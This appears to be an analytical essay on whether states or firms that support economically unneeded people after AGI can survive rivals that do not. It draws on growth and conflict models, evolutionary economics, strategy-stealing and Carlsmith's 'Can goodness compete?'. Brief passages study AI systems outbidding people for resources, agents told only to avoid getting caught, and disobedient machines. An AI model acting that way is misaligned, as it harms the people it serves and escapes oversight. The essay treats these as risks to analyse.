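# Whether institutions committed to protecting people survive competition with rivals that are not

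## What the question is and why it arises

Some states and firms commit to supporting people who do no work for them, pay them no taxes and will never fight for them. Their rivals can spend the same money on factories, research or weapons. The question is whether protective institutions can survive this competition, which is an old worry about welfare states. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, would raise it on a much larger scale, because a country might no longer need most of its population.

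Arden and Brack are two imaginary states some years after AGI. Each has 100 million inhabitants and produces €20 trillion a year. In both, machines run the farms, the ministries and the army, and neither government needs its inhabitants for anything. Arden's constitution still guarantees each of them a decent living, which costs €10,000 a head, or €1 trillion a year. Brack guarantees nothing and spends the same amount on data centres and missiles. The two are otherwise equal. The questions are whether Arden will still exist in fifty years, how big it will be compared with Brack, and whether it will still be paying for the guarantee.

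Arden has a *protective charter*, a binding commitment by a firm or state to support people whether or not they are useful to it. A firm, for instance, could bind itself to keep paying workers whom its machines have replaced. The *dependents* are the people a charter protects who contribute nothing the institution needs, in Arden's case all 100 million. Some of them may keep busy, and may even earn money from one another, but they are still dependents because Arden could do without them. An institution's *upkeep* is the amount it spends on its dependents in a year, which for Arden is a trillion euros. Brack is an *unconstrained rival*, a competitor that has no protective charter and spends nothing on dependents. Few real governments would fit that description exactly, because a state that leaves its population to starve will probably have to spend something on guarding itself against them.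 That spending would narrow Arden's disadvantage.

Whether Arden's bill shrinks relative to its output depends on what it has promised. Suppose it has promised a certain standard of living, which is *fixed upkeep*. If output then grows tenfold, the bill stays at €1 trillion and falls from 5% of output to 0.5%. If Arden has instead promised its people a twentieth of whatever the country produces, which is *proportional upkeep*, the bill also grows tenfold and stays at 5% of output.

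Germany has something close to a real charter, which its constitutional court set out in the *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010*. Human dignity and the principle of the social welfare state together guarantee "each person in need of assistance" the means of physical existence and a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life. The legislature may not take that right away, but it chooses the amount and must keep it in step with the country's stage of development. According to the press release on the ruling, *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book of the Code* (2010), the court approved a method based on what the poorest fifth of single-person households spend, leaving out households on social assistance. It rejected the practice of raising the amount in line with pensions, which partly follow gross wages, because wages have no bearing on what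 a person needs to live. German upkeep is therefore between fixed and proportional, since it rises as poor households spend more but no rule ties it to output. The method would stop working in Arden, where nearly everybody lives on the guarantee and hardly any households would be left for comparison.

### Three ways to lose a charter

A charter can disappear because the institution holding it is destroyed (*elimination*), shrinks relative to its rivals until it hardly matters (*dilution*), or drops the charter (*abandonment*). These call for different evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one as if it settled another.

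In the plainest case, a rival eliminates the institution that protects people. A less protective state conquers a more protective one, or a cheaper competitor bankrupts a firm that kept its old workers on the payroll. The evidence has to come from wars, bankruptcies, and models of how large a handicap must be before it is fatal. Cause is hard to establish, because a welfare state can lose a war for reasons unrelated to welfare. To blame the defeat on its commitment to protecting people, one would need to know that the money spent on dependents would otherwise have paid for the army divisions it lacked.

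Dilution is slower and can be comfortable. Suppose upkeep lowers Arden's growth by one percentage point, to 4% a year, while Brack grows by 5%. After seventy years, Arden's share of the pair's combined output has fallen from a half to about a third. Arden is also more than fifteen times richer than it was, and its dependents may be living very well. The loss matters if relative size affects outcomes such as who wins a war, the terms of a treaty or the price of things in fixed supply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the last of these. AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became unaffordable, despite rapid measured economic growth.

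The arithmetic also depends on Brack investing what it saves. If Brack's rulers spend their trillion on palaces, its charter does not make Arden fall behind. And with fixed upkeep, the gap in growth rates should narrow as Arden gets richer, so that Arden's share levels off instead of shrinking towards zero. Judging dilution therefore requires knowing what the rivals did with the money they saved, as well as how fast protective and unprotective institutions grew.

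In a case of abandonment, Arden survives and may even keep pace with Brack, but its parliament repeals the guarantee. Maps and output figures will not show the repeal, because the state still exists and its economy is still growing. One has to look at statutes, budgets, contracts and court rulings, and even these can mislead, because a government can let a charter's protections lapse without repealing any of it. Germany left its cash benefits for asylum seekers unchanged from 1993 while prices rose, and in 2012 the Bundesverfassungsgericht found them "evidently insufficient". The court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012* treat the guarantee behind those benefits as a human right, which does not depend on citizenship.

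Not every retreat from a charter is a defeat in competition. Since 1 July 2026, a benefit claimant in Germany who deliberately turns down a suitable job can temporarily lose the entire cash payment, as the Hungarian daily Népszava reported in *Bekeményít Németország* (2026). The Bundestag passed the reform by 320 votes to 268. According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24, in *Zmiany w zasiłkach w Niemczech od 1 lipca 2026*, Friedrich Merz had campaigned on savings of tens of billions of euros, but the government forecast only tens of millions, out of roughly €41 billion budgeted for benefits and related costs in 2026. Supporters defended the change as fair to taxpayers and as a way of getting people into jobs. With forecast savings this small, cutting the cost of protection to compete with foreign rivals can hardly have been the motive. Anyone who attributes abandoned charters to competition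 has to show, case by case, that competition was the cause.

The three ways also overlap. A government that fears conquest, or merely relative decline, may drop its charter long before either happens. This will appear in the historical record as an abandonment, although the cause was a threat of elimination.

All three depend on the idea of *selection*, which is change in a population of institutions because some grow, survive or are copied more than others. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) contains an audience member's notes on a talk that set out the worry in a few steps. The talk argued that the form of a society's institutions affects both how well its members live and how well the society competes. Institutions are therefore under selection, and under enough competition a technology that looks harmless can lower welfare by giving an advantage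 to institutions that limit welfare. Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. His doubt is understandable, because the opening steps are close to truisms and leave open which institutions selection favours. For example, if healthy, schooled and reasonably contented people make a state stronger, selection favours the states that look after them.

### Why the scale is new

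For most of the modern period, states seem to have had practical reasons to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, point out that states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that this reliance pushed them towards public schooling and wider political rights. Governments had to educate children if they wanted skilled workers, and had reason to give the whole population a stake in the country if they wanted a motivated mass army. Even dictatorships needed people to staff the police.

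Governments still rely on people's labour for much of their revenue. In the United States, Kulveit and colleagues note, labour's share of national output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income tax provides almost a quarter of tax revenue on average, though some of it falls on capital income and pensions (OECD, 2025). Taxes on company profits provided 11.9% in 2023, according to *Revenue Statistics 2025*. There is little sign yet that governments are becoming less dependent on wages. Between 2023 and 2024, the OECD found, social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with figures, and revenue from personal income tax rose in 28, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour.

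States' self-interest has never fully coincided with protecting people. States have robbed, expelled and murdered people whose work they could have used. They have also supported people who could do nothing for them, such as the severely disabled and the very old. But a working majority paid for that support, and its members could expect to grow old or already had elderly parents. Germany's basic benefit goes to about 5.2 million people, and RMF24 reports that 3.8 million of them are able to work. Penalising them for refusing a job makes sense only because job centres are trying to get them back into employment, and in Arden there would be no jobs to offer them.

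This prospect makes the question new in scale. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* observed in 2025 that AGI is the stated goal of the major AI companies. They define it as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a slightly lower bar than the definition used here. Today a useful majority pays for the upkeep of a minority. If the companies succeed, nearly everyone will depend on that upkeep, and the government's own need for a healthy and cooperative population will no longer give it a reason to pay.

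### Two neighbouring questions

People often confuse the question of whether such institutions can survive with the question of whether human labour can compete with AI. Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, separated the two in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He thinks human labour cannot compete in the long run, and he rejects the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, because those people would still need the means to pay. But he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from what those values are about. For example, when a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. The arrangement need not fail just because the children contribute nothing to the guarding.

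In today's economy, the same person often fills all these roles by working, for their own reasons, to support themselves. After AGI, the roles could be split. In Arden, machines would do the labour, whoever controls Arden would supply the values, and the dependents would be in the position of the sleeping children. The story already assumes that human labour is uncompetitive, which is why they are dependents. Whether Arden's values are competitive is a separate question, and the answer depends on what Arden gives up by caring about 100 million people when Brack does not.

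Besides costing money, protecting people may make an institution easier to threaten. Carlsmith lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" as a possible "unique vulnerability" of good values. Brack can threaten Arden's cities, which Arden must shield, while Brack has nothing comparable to lose. The *strategy-stealing assumption* holds that an actor with good values can copy any strategy a rival uses to gain resources, and so has no inherent handicap. That assumption may fail in this case. Some of the cost of a charter could therefore be defence spending, which a calculation based on food and housing would leave out.

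The other related question is whether AI systems do what people tell them. Researchers on technical AI alignment use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of making a system pursue the goal its owners intended. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a tax that comes from the content of the goal itself, and upkeep is a tax of that second kind. If engineers eliminated the technical tax, Arden would still owe its trillion. Brack's machines might obey its rulers perfectly, and that obedience is what would make Brack dangerous. Arden's machines might be just as obedient if its parliament ordered them to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly that whole societies can drift away from human interests while every AI system in them meets its own specification. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in such gradual scenarios.

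Disobedient machines could also end an institution's commitment to protecting people, even if that protection cost nothing. To isolate the effect of competition, we have to assume that the machines obey.

### What can count as evidence

The evidence on the remaining question is all indirect. Formal models can show when a given burden would drive an institution to extinction, but their results depend on assumptions about growth and conflict. Arguments about strategy help identify which of a rival's methods a protective institution could copy, and cost estimates indicate how expensive it would be to support the people it protects. In experiments, researchers can make people or AI systems compete and record what happens to third parties who have no power in the game. Real cases include companies that promised to look after workers they no longer needed, AI companies that wrote public commitments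 into their founding documents, welfare states under pressure from trade and war, and states that live on oil and hardly tax their people. Treaties offer evidence on whether rivals can agree to bear a burden together, and periods when one power dominated its neighbours offer evidence on whether a protector with a large enough lead can bear it alone.

None of this evidence comes from a world in which most people are economically unnecessary, because no institution has yet faced one. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the protection people get from being needed is hard to notice "because we have never seen its absence". People in every welfare state so far have had that protection, so the survival of those states may make Arden's chances look better than they are. But those states were also far poorer than Arden would be, and keeping a person alive took a much larger share of what they produced,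 so their record may also make Arden's chances look worse than they are. Nobody knows which error is larger.

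## Formal models: when a cost leads to elimination

The fear that Brack will displace Arden is a version of an argument economists have been having about firms since 1950. If institutions differ, each mostly goes on behaving as it did before, and some kinds grow faster than others, the faster-growing kinds will make up more and more of the population. The same will happen among states, even if nobody in Brack wishes Arden harm, if some states have charters and others don't, constitutions are hard to change, and the states without charters build up capital faster.

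### The selection argument

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that the market sorts firms by their results, even though no firm in an uncertain world can know which action will maximise its profits. He was objecting to economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profits. In his analogy, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long all the remaining traffic is on that road, though none of the drivers knew about the petrol. Similarly, firms that make profits stay in business, firms that make losses disappear, and other firms copy whatever the survivors seem to have in common. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

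He argued that a firm can survive without maximizing profit, as long as it makes some profit and does better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". By that standard, Arden can keep its charter and survive as long as its rivals waste as much in some other way.

Milton Friedman set a stricter condition for survival in a 1953 essay on economic method. He argued that a business will prosper and expand if its conduct happens to match profit maximisation, and will otherwise decline and fail unless someone outside keeps funding it. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profits, because firms that behave differently will not last. If he was right, a firm that supports people it does not need will fail unless an outsider covers the cost.

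Sidney Winter's doctoral dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), used simple models of an evolving industry to examine whether Friedman's conclusion follows. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter reported that the conclusion depends on several key assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned. One difficulty is that selection needs a lasting rule of conduct to work on, because a firm that does the profitable thing by accident may not do it next year, and other firms cannot learn it. Another is that selection is weak when competition is weak. *Competition and Selection* (Winter 2008) describes "maximise or die" as an informal summary of a family of theorems, each of which needs strong assumptions.

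A charter provides inheritance because it binds future governments. The more firmly it binds them, the more consistently Arden will repeat the behaviour that selection may penalise.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the argument to AI. He took three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: members of a population vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He thinks AI agents will meet all three, and quickly, because many generations of software can pass within one human generation. He argues that agents under weak constraints will generally beat agents under strong ones because they have more options. For example, an AI told never to break the law must pass up opportunities that an AI told not to get caught can take. He also expects companies and countries that resist handing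 decisions to AI to lose out, although he says unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

The point about options also applies to states. Brack can do everything Arden can do, and can also decline to pay. But an extra option may be worth a great deal or almost nothing, and Lewontin's conditions do not determine how far or how fast a population will change. They are also hard to apply to history. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) describes a population whose height changes from one generation to the next even though nobody in the second generation has a reproductive advantage. Charters could likewise become rarer because the states that had them went through one bad spell, even if charters were no lasting handicap. To find out whether a handicap is fatal, one has to quantify it.

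### What upkeep does to growth

Let K be Arden's capital, meaning everything it can use to produce more: factories, power stations, data centres. If Arden reinvested all it could spare, K would grow at a rate g each year. Let c be its upkeep, fixed at a level of provision. The yearly change in capital is then

dK/dt = gK − c

Brack starts with the same capital, K₀, and pays no upkeep, so after t years it has K₀e^(gt). Solving the equation for Arden gives

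K(t) = c/g + (K₀ − c/g)e^(gt)

The quantity c/g has a simple meaning. It is the sum that, growing at rate g, yields exactly c a year for ever. Promising fixed upkeep therefore has the same effect as putting c/g into a fund for the dependents on the first day and competing with what remains. Dividing Arden's capital by Brack's gives Arden's relative size:

K(t) / K₀e^(gt) = 1 − c/(gK₀) + [c/(gK₀)]e^(−gt)

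The last term fades with time, and relative size settles at 1 − c/(gK₀).

With K₀ = 100, g = 10% and c = 2, each state could add 10 to its capital in the first year, but Arden adds only 8. The fund is worth 2/0.10 = 20, which leaves Arden 80 to compete with. After ten years Arden has about 237 and Brack 272, so Arden is 87% of Brack's size. After thirty years it is 81% of Brack's size, and it never falls below 80%.

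This calculation depends on upkeep as a share of the surplus, the amount a state could otherwise invest, and not as a share of output. If Arden could invest a quarter of its output, or €5 trillion, its charter's €1 trillion upkeep would use a fifth of that, and the limit would again be 80%. In the earlier example, upkeep held Arden's growth at 4% against Brack's 5%, and Arden's share of combined output fell to a third in seventy years. With fixed upkeep, its share would still be about 45% by then, close to its eventual 44%.

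Upkeep ruins Arden outright only if it exceeds the whole surplus (c > gK₀), which forces Arden to consume its capital. In the numerical example with c = 12, capital shrinks slowly at first, then faster, and runs out in the eighteenth year. With c = 10, capital stays at 100 forever while Brack grows, so Arden survives, but its size relative to Brack's falls towards zero. In the case where Arden owes €1 trillion, the bill would have to be more than five times as large to ruin it.

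A fixed bill may be too optimistic an assumption. German courts, for example, require the guaranteed minimum to keep step with the country's development. If upkeep grows at a rate n, lower than g, the fund has to be bigger, and the limit becomes

1 − c/((g − n)K₀)

With the same starting bill of 2, Arden settles at 60% of Brack's size if n = 5%, and its relative size falls toward zero if n = 8%. If n = 9%, Arden runs out of capital after 69 years, even though the same starting bill reduced its relative size by only a fifth when the bill stayed flat. The safety of a promise to let upkeep rise therefore depends on how far the growth rate of capital exceeds that of the bill.

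If proportional upkeep reduces Arden's annual growth rate by u, then dK/dt = (g − u)K, and Arden's size relative to Brack's shrinks as e^(−ut). At one percentage point a year, the ratio halves about every 69 years (ln 2/0.01), indefinitely.

The following figures all assume K₀ = 100 and g = 10%.

| Arden's upkeep | Size relative to Brack after 20 years | After 70 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
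| Fixed at 2 | 83% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 at first, growing 5% a year | 75% | 61% | 60% |
| 2% of capital every year | 67% | 25% | falls towards zero |
| Fixed at 12 | nothing left | nothing left | nothing left |

These results assume that growth continues at the same pace. If g is 10% for twenty years and 2% afterward, fixed upkeep of 2 eventually leaves Arden at 69% of Brack's size, because upkeep stays large relative to Arden's capital for much longer. A protective state therefore does better when fast growth lasts than when a boom ends early.

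The calculation also uses the same g for both states. If Arden's is half a point higher, at 10.5%, perhaps because it has better universities or fewer coups, it overtakes Brack in about 42 years while still paying the full fixed upkeep. If Arden's is half a point lower, it falls behind without limit, even if it repeals the charter. This is because a lasting difference in growth rates compounds, while a fixed bill reduces Arden's relative size only once.

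### What the rival's owners consume

Brack has so far reinvested every euro it saved. Real owners also consume, and economists who study market selection build this in. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled an economy of capitalists who each own one firm and cannot borrow. Every year an owner decides how much of the firm's revenue to consume and how much to put back. The choice depends on the owner's discount factor, a number below one that gives the weight of next year's enjoyment relative to this year's. Write β for the discount factor and R for the return on an extra euro of investment. Blume and Easley proved that owner k's share of all capital shrinks to nothing, relative to owner h, if the running product

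(β_k R_k)/(β_h R_h)

taken over all years so far, tends to zero. An owner with equally good investments but less patience dwindles, and so does an equally patient owner with worse investments. What people like to consume within a given year makes no difference.

Pensions in Arden and palaces in Brack are thus alike in their effect on growth. Arden's handicap is its total consumption minus Brack's, which may be far less than its upkeep. If Brack's owners consume a fixed amount d each year, Arden's relative size tends to

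(gK₀ − c)/(gK₀ − d)

With c = 2 and d = 1, the limit rises from 80% to 89%. With d = 2 the handicap disappears, and with d = 3 Arden ends up larger than Brack. Owners often spend more as they get richer, which favours Arden further. If Brack's owners take 1% of its capital every year while Arden's bill stays at 2, Arden spends twice as much as they do at first but still overtakes Brack within nineteen years. Arden loses these gains if Brack's owners consume nothing.

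When people can trade with one another, the accuracy of their beliefs matters as well. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys the results. In Blume and Easley's 1992 paper, a trader who saves at the highest rate and bets according to the true probabilities eventually owns everything. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that, among equally patient traders in complete markets, only those with accurate beliefs survive. In a complete market, anyone can buy or sell, in advance, a claim to wealth in every possible future. A trader who thinks some future is practically impossible will sell claims on it cheaply to somebody who expects it. Over time, the claims on what actually happens end up with the people who judged the odds correctly. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended the result to every efficient allocation in an economy with bounded resources, and found that attitudes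 to risk do not affect who survives.

If this carried over to states, Arden could offset part of the cost of its charter by forecasting better than Brack. But there are reasons to be cautious about applying these theorems to states. A trader "vanishes" in them when its share of wealth goes to zero, which is dilution and not elimination. Because total resources in the theorems are bounded, a vanishing share also means vanishing consumption, whereas Arden's people could grow rich on a shrinking share of a growing world economy. The traders can also consume less as they get poorer. A charter forbids such cuts, so in a world without growth, a fixed bill could exhaust an institution whose share would only shrink under the theorems' assumptions.

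The results also weaken when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, over-optimistic traders push up the price of assets, and sensible traders respond by consuming more and saving less until they are eliminated. States are much closer to the case of incomplete markets, since they cannot buy insurance against a rival inventing a better weapon. The theorems are most useful as a guide to what to compare, which is everything the two sides consume and how well they foresee events.

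### When the larger side can attack

In all these models Arden keeps what it owns. Once Brack can take it by force, a smaller relative size becomes a danger to Arden's existence. Economists who study conflict often use a *contest function*, a formula that turns the two sides' forces into chances of winning. If Arden's forces are A and Brack's are B, Arden's chance is

A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The exponent m determines how much an advantage in forces raises a side's chance of winning. At m = 1, a side with twice the forces wins two times in three. At a very high m, the bigger side almost always wins.

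Suppose both states put the same share of their output into arms, and Arden has reached its limit of 80% of Brack's size. The charter then lowers Arden's chance of winning from 50% to 44% (0.8/1.8) at m = 1, and from 50% to 25% (0.328/1.328) at m = 5. Under proportional upkeep, Arden's chance keeps falling. When Arden has shrunk to half of Brack's size, its chance is 33% at m = 1 and 3% at m = 5.

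Nobody knows what m would be for a war between highly automated states. Forces that can concentrate quickly and destroy the other side's forces in one blow would suggest a high value, while wars of attrition over fortified ground would suggest a low one. Repeated wars compound the disadvantage at any value of m. A state with a charter that has to win three wars in a row against rivals without one has a chance of about 9% at m = 1 and 1.5% at m = 5. But even a state with no charter would have only a 12.5% chance against three equal opponents. If all-or-nothing wars are frequent, few states of either kind survive for long, and the charter explains only a small part of why they are eliminated. Historical evidence is needed to establish how often that actually happens.

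Arden can improve its odds by spending a larger share of its output on arms, because the formula compares forces, not economies. At 80% of Brack's size, it can match Brack's army by spending 5% of its output where Brack spends 4%. The extra spending slows Arden's growth, and it no longer closes the gap if Brack mobilises fully. A *defensive advantage*, meaning technology that makes resources much easier to hold than to seize, would help more. If each of Arden's units counts for 1.25 of Brack's when fighting on its own ground, this offsets Brack's larger size and the chance is back to even. When upkeep is fixed, the timing of a war has a limited effect. At m = 5, Arden's chance has already fallen to 34% after ten years, and further delay never lowers it below 25%.

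### What weakens the argument

Selection can be too weak to matter. As Alchian stressed, it works only on institutions that exist, so if every state spends heavily on something useless, there is no leaner rival to win. Luck can also hide a modest handicap for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if heirs take over the game, a dozen pairs will still be playing after a thousand years. The long survival of a few institutions therefore proves little about their merits unless we know how many started. Failures are weak evidence too, because distinguishing a 44% chance of winning a war from an even chance would take records of roughly 300 wars,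 and there are only about 200 states.

Selection can favour less skilled firms when luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme, because very good results are then increasingly due to luck. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes this result from a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on both skill and luck.

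Shocks are a different problem because they can hit everyone who made the same choice. In Kuhle's *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), each entrepreneur chooses between two technologies in every period. The first succeeds with probability P, which is above one half. The second succeeds whenever the first fails, and anyone who chose the one that failed goes out of business. Perfectly rational entrepreneurs all choose the first technology, so they survive or fail together, and the chance that any are left after t periods is P^t. With P at 90%, that is about half a per cent after fifty periods. Entrepreneurs who choose partly at random are individually less likely to survive, but some of them choose the successful technology in every period, so the group never dies out.

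Unconstrained rivals might be similarly exposed if they all put the money they save into one best plan. However, the result depends heavily on Kuhle's assumption of an unlimited number of entrepreneurs. Those who choose by tossing a fair coin lose half their number every period, so a thousand of them would probably be gone after about ten periods. A handful of states is too few to ensure that any survive this way. A charter also does not by itself make Arden choose a different technology from Brack's.

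Firms that pay out too much face a related danger. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) studies firms whose owners choose how much of the earnings to withdraw. In Blume and Easley's summary, owners who maximise the expected value of their dividends leave only a limited amount in the firm, so a long enough string of losses bankrupts it. The best policy for the owners is therefore not the one that keeps the firm alive longest. An unconstrained rival whose owners maximised their expected dividends would be vulnerable to the same kind of bankruptcy.

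Fixed upkeep also makes Arden fragile, because it does not fall in a bad year. In the numerical example, Arden's surplus covers the upkeep only while its capital is above c/g, or 20. If a disaster at the start destroyed 85% of each state's capital, both would have 15 left. Brack would begin to grow again, but Arden would owe 2 a year out of a surplus of 1.5, and its capital would shrink to nothing. After ten years of growth, only a loss of more than 91% would have this effect. A protective institution is most vulnerable to shocks when it is young or poor, and it might reasonably write an emergency clause into its charter.

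Adjustment can also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites models by Carroll and Harrison in which competing organisations take a very long time to approach the predicted outcome, and weaker strategies often survive because they gained an early foothold. If dilution takes seventy years, the technology and alliances that caused it may change before it is complete.

Slow copying also protects charters, but repealing one is among the easier things to copy. Much of what makes a rival strong, such as the habits of its engineers, is hard to see or reproduce, whereas anyone can see that a rival has no charter, and a parliament can repeal its own in one vote. Alchian's imitators copy whatever visible successes have in common, whether or not it caused the success. If the fastest-growing states happen to have no charters, other governments may drop theirs even where keeping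 them did almost no harm. Governments can therefore abandon charters decades before differences in growth would have forced them to.

Simple growth equations leave out the effect of prices on selection among firms. As one kind of firm expands, it raises the price of what it buys and lowers the price of what it sells, so its advantage may shrink or disappear. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, only profit maximisers last if the economy settles down, but it can instead cycle forever. Blume and Easley add in a later survey that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way. If unconstrained rivals all spend their savings on the same chips and electricity, part of those savings will go to the sellers through higher prices.

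Market power weakens selection further. In a fiercely competitive market, prices are too low to cover upkeep, but a firm with a monopoly can pay for it out of its profits. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports William Barnett's finding that large organisations can survive despite being weak competitors, because their size brings them institutional protection. Firms with lower costs may also hold back output to keep prices up. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* gives this as a reason why firms' growth can look random even when some firms are plainly better than others.

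Investors can also keep a protective firm going, which is the outside help Friedman allowed for. Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete and investors disagree about which firms will do well, those with mistaken beliefs may fund unprofitable firms indefinitely, and may even get richer. Investors who knowingly accept a lower return for the sake of a firm's charter could fund a protective firm in the same way, but it would depend on their wealth and on their heirs' willingness to continue.

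## Whether a protective institution can copy its rivals

In the growth equations, Arden falls behind because it supports its dependents every year from the start. If it could behave exactly like Brack until the contest was over and look after people afterwards, it would lose almost nothing. Some writers on the long-term future think actors with good values could do this. Whether the plan suits an institution's charter depends on how long the people the charter protects can wait for help.

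### The case for copying

The strategy-stealing assumption is named after an argument in the mathematics of games. In symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, brought the phrase into discussions of AI in 2019. Suppose people with obedient AI control half the world's computers, land and minerals, and hostile AI systems control the other half. If people can copy every method the hostile systems use to gain more, they should still have about half in the long run. The same reasoning applies if they start with 99% or 1%.

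Christiano put the assumption forward hesitantly and listed many ways it could fail. He also suggested applying it only to people's long-term preferences. Those who care less than average about the distant future will end up with less influence over it. That is awkward for Arden, because a promise to feed 100 million people this year is a very short-term preference.

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, used an example from space to argue for using resources on welfare later. Two civilisations begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want star systems full of people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could stop the Locusts from taking nearly everything by sending out self-replicating probes just as fast, settling the most distant galaxies within reach,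 and only then using resources on welfare.

The Eudaimonians' probes would only have to carry one extra thing, an instruction to start producing welfare at the end. A probe must already store the AI that runs it, star maps and a huge technical library, so the instruction might add a billionth to its data, and the data would be a small part of its mass. Shulman estimated that this would slow the probes by about one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

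Even that would be fatal in an endless race, but this race has an end because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already out of reach. Shulman expected error-correcting codes to keep the instruction intact through all the copying. He also thought the Eudaimonians could match the Locusts' waste. They would burn whole star systems for speed early on, when a small gain in speed could win many new systems, and stop once few unclaimed systems were left. The plan takes great self-control, which is easier to program into a probe than to get from a legislature. The Eudaimonians must also be able to defend what they have settled while they wait.

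### People who cannot wait

Arden has 100 million people to feed during the race, while the happy people in Shulman's example do not exist until it is over.

In the earlier numerical example, a fixed bill of 2 left Arden at 80% of Brack's size in the long run. If Arden paid nothing for the first ten years, it would settle at 93%, and if it paid nothing for thirty, it would settle at 99%, which is nearly as good as Shulman's result. But its dependents would have starved by then, so postponing the whole bill would amount to abandoning them.

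Postponing part of the bill is more realistic. Suppose a quarter of it pays for things people need every year, and Arden puts off the rest for thirty years. Arden then settles at about 94% of Brack's size. Even if it paid all the arrears at once in year thirty, without interest, it would settle at about 92%. But if the arrears accrued interest at 10% a year, as fast as Arden's capital grows, the whole gain would disappear and Arden would be back at 80%. So putting off payment helps only to the extent that the dependents give something up.

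### Hostages and forbidden methods

Cost is not the only obstacle to copying a rival. Carlsmith's *Can goodness compete?* lists several reasons strategy-stealing can fail, and the one that applies best to an institution with a protective charter is the need to defend vulnerable people. Arden can build the same missiles as Brack and make the same threats, but the threats are less useful to Arden because it has more to lose if they go wrong.

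Suppose both states claim the same mineral field. Arden values getting the field at 10, giving it up to Brack at 7, and a war at 0, because millions of its people would die. Brack values getting the field at 10, losing it at 1, and a war at 0. Either side can issue an ultimatum. If the other side resists, the ultimatum has a 60% chance of winning the field and a 40% chance of starting the war, so it is worth 6 to the side that issues it. Brack prefers that to tossing a coin for the field, which is worth 5.5. Arden prefers giving up the field, worth 7, to issuing its own ultimatum, worth 6, or resisting Brack's, worth 4.2. Brack therefore issues an ultimatum, Arden gives way, and Brack gets the field without a war.

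Critics of the strategy-stealing assumption use games like this to show that it holds reliably only when one side's loss is always the other's gain. Its defenders reply that a contest over long-run resources comes close to that, at least for people who care almost entirely about their final share. Arden's charter commits it to caring about more than its final share. But the size of the problem depends on Brack. If Brack's rulers fear for their own lives and data centres, and also put losing the field at 7, they will prefer the coin toss to an ultimatum. New technology could make things worse for Arden. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists much easier blackmail and extortion among the possible effects of AI.

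Carlsmith also worries about rivals who lie, cheat and steal when good actors will not. This worry applies less to a charter than to good values in general. Arden has promised to support people, which doesn't stop it from spying on Brack or bluffing in negotiations. But the charter does limit how Arden treats its own territory. Brack can clear a city to make room for solar panels, whereas Arden would first have to house the inhabitants elsewhere. Brack can also run dangerous experiments next to its towns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that fast growth could put the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety ahead of the others, and could reward whoever grabs newly valuable resources first. But an accident that destroys data centres would hurt Brack as much as Arden, so Arden has an extra reason for caution only where people could be harmed.

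Arden must also pay to stop future governments from breaking its promise. It needs courts, auditors and machines that those governments cannot quietly retrain. According to Carlsmith, actors who do not mind what their successors value can save the expense of controlling them. Brack has no promise to protect, but its rulers presumably want to stay in power, so they will pay for loyal machines too. Arden might also be slower. If its citizens insist on understanding what their machines do before approving it, they cannot copy a strategy too complicated for them to follow.

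When a listener questioned the list, Carlsmith admitted that he was picking whichever possible rival had the advantage. A real rival may have people of its own to protect, or different scruples. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

### Waste that an agreement can cure

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse a wasteful race with a real handicap. In a wasteful race, everyone ends up worse off than if they had made some possible agreement. For example, two states that build huge arsenals because they fear each other would both prefer smaller ones. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier to reach. But a real handicap remains even when nothing is wasted, and the rival who benefits from it has no reason to negotiate it away.

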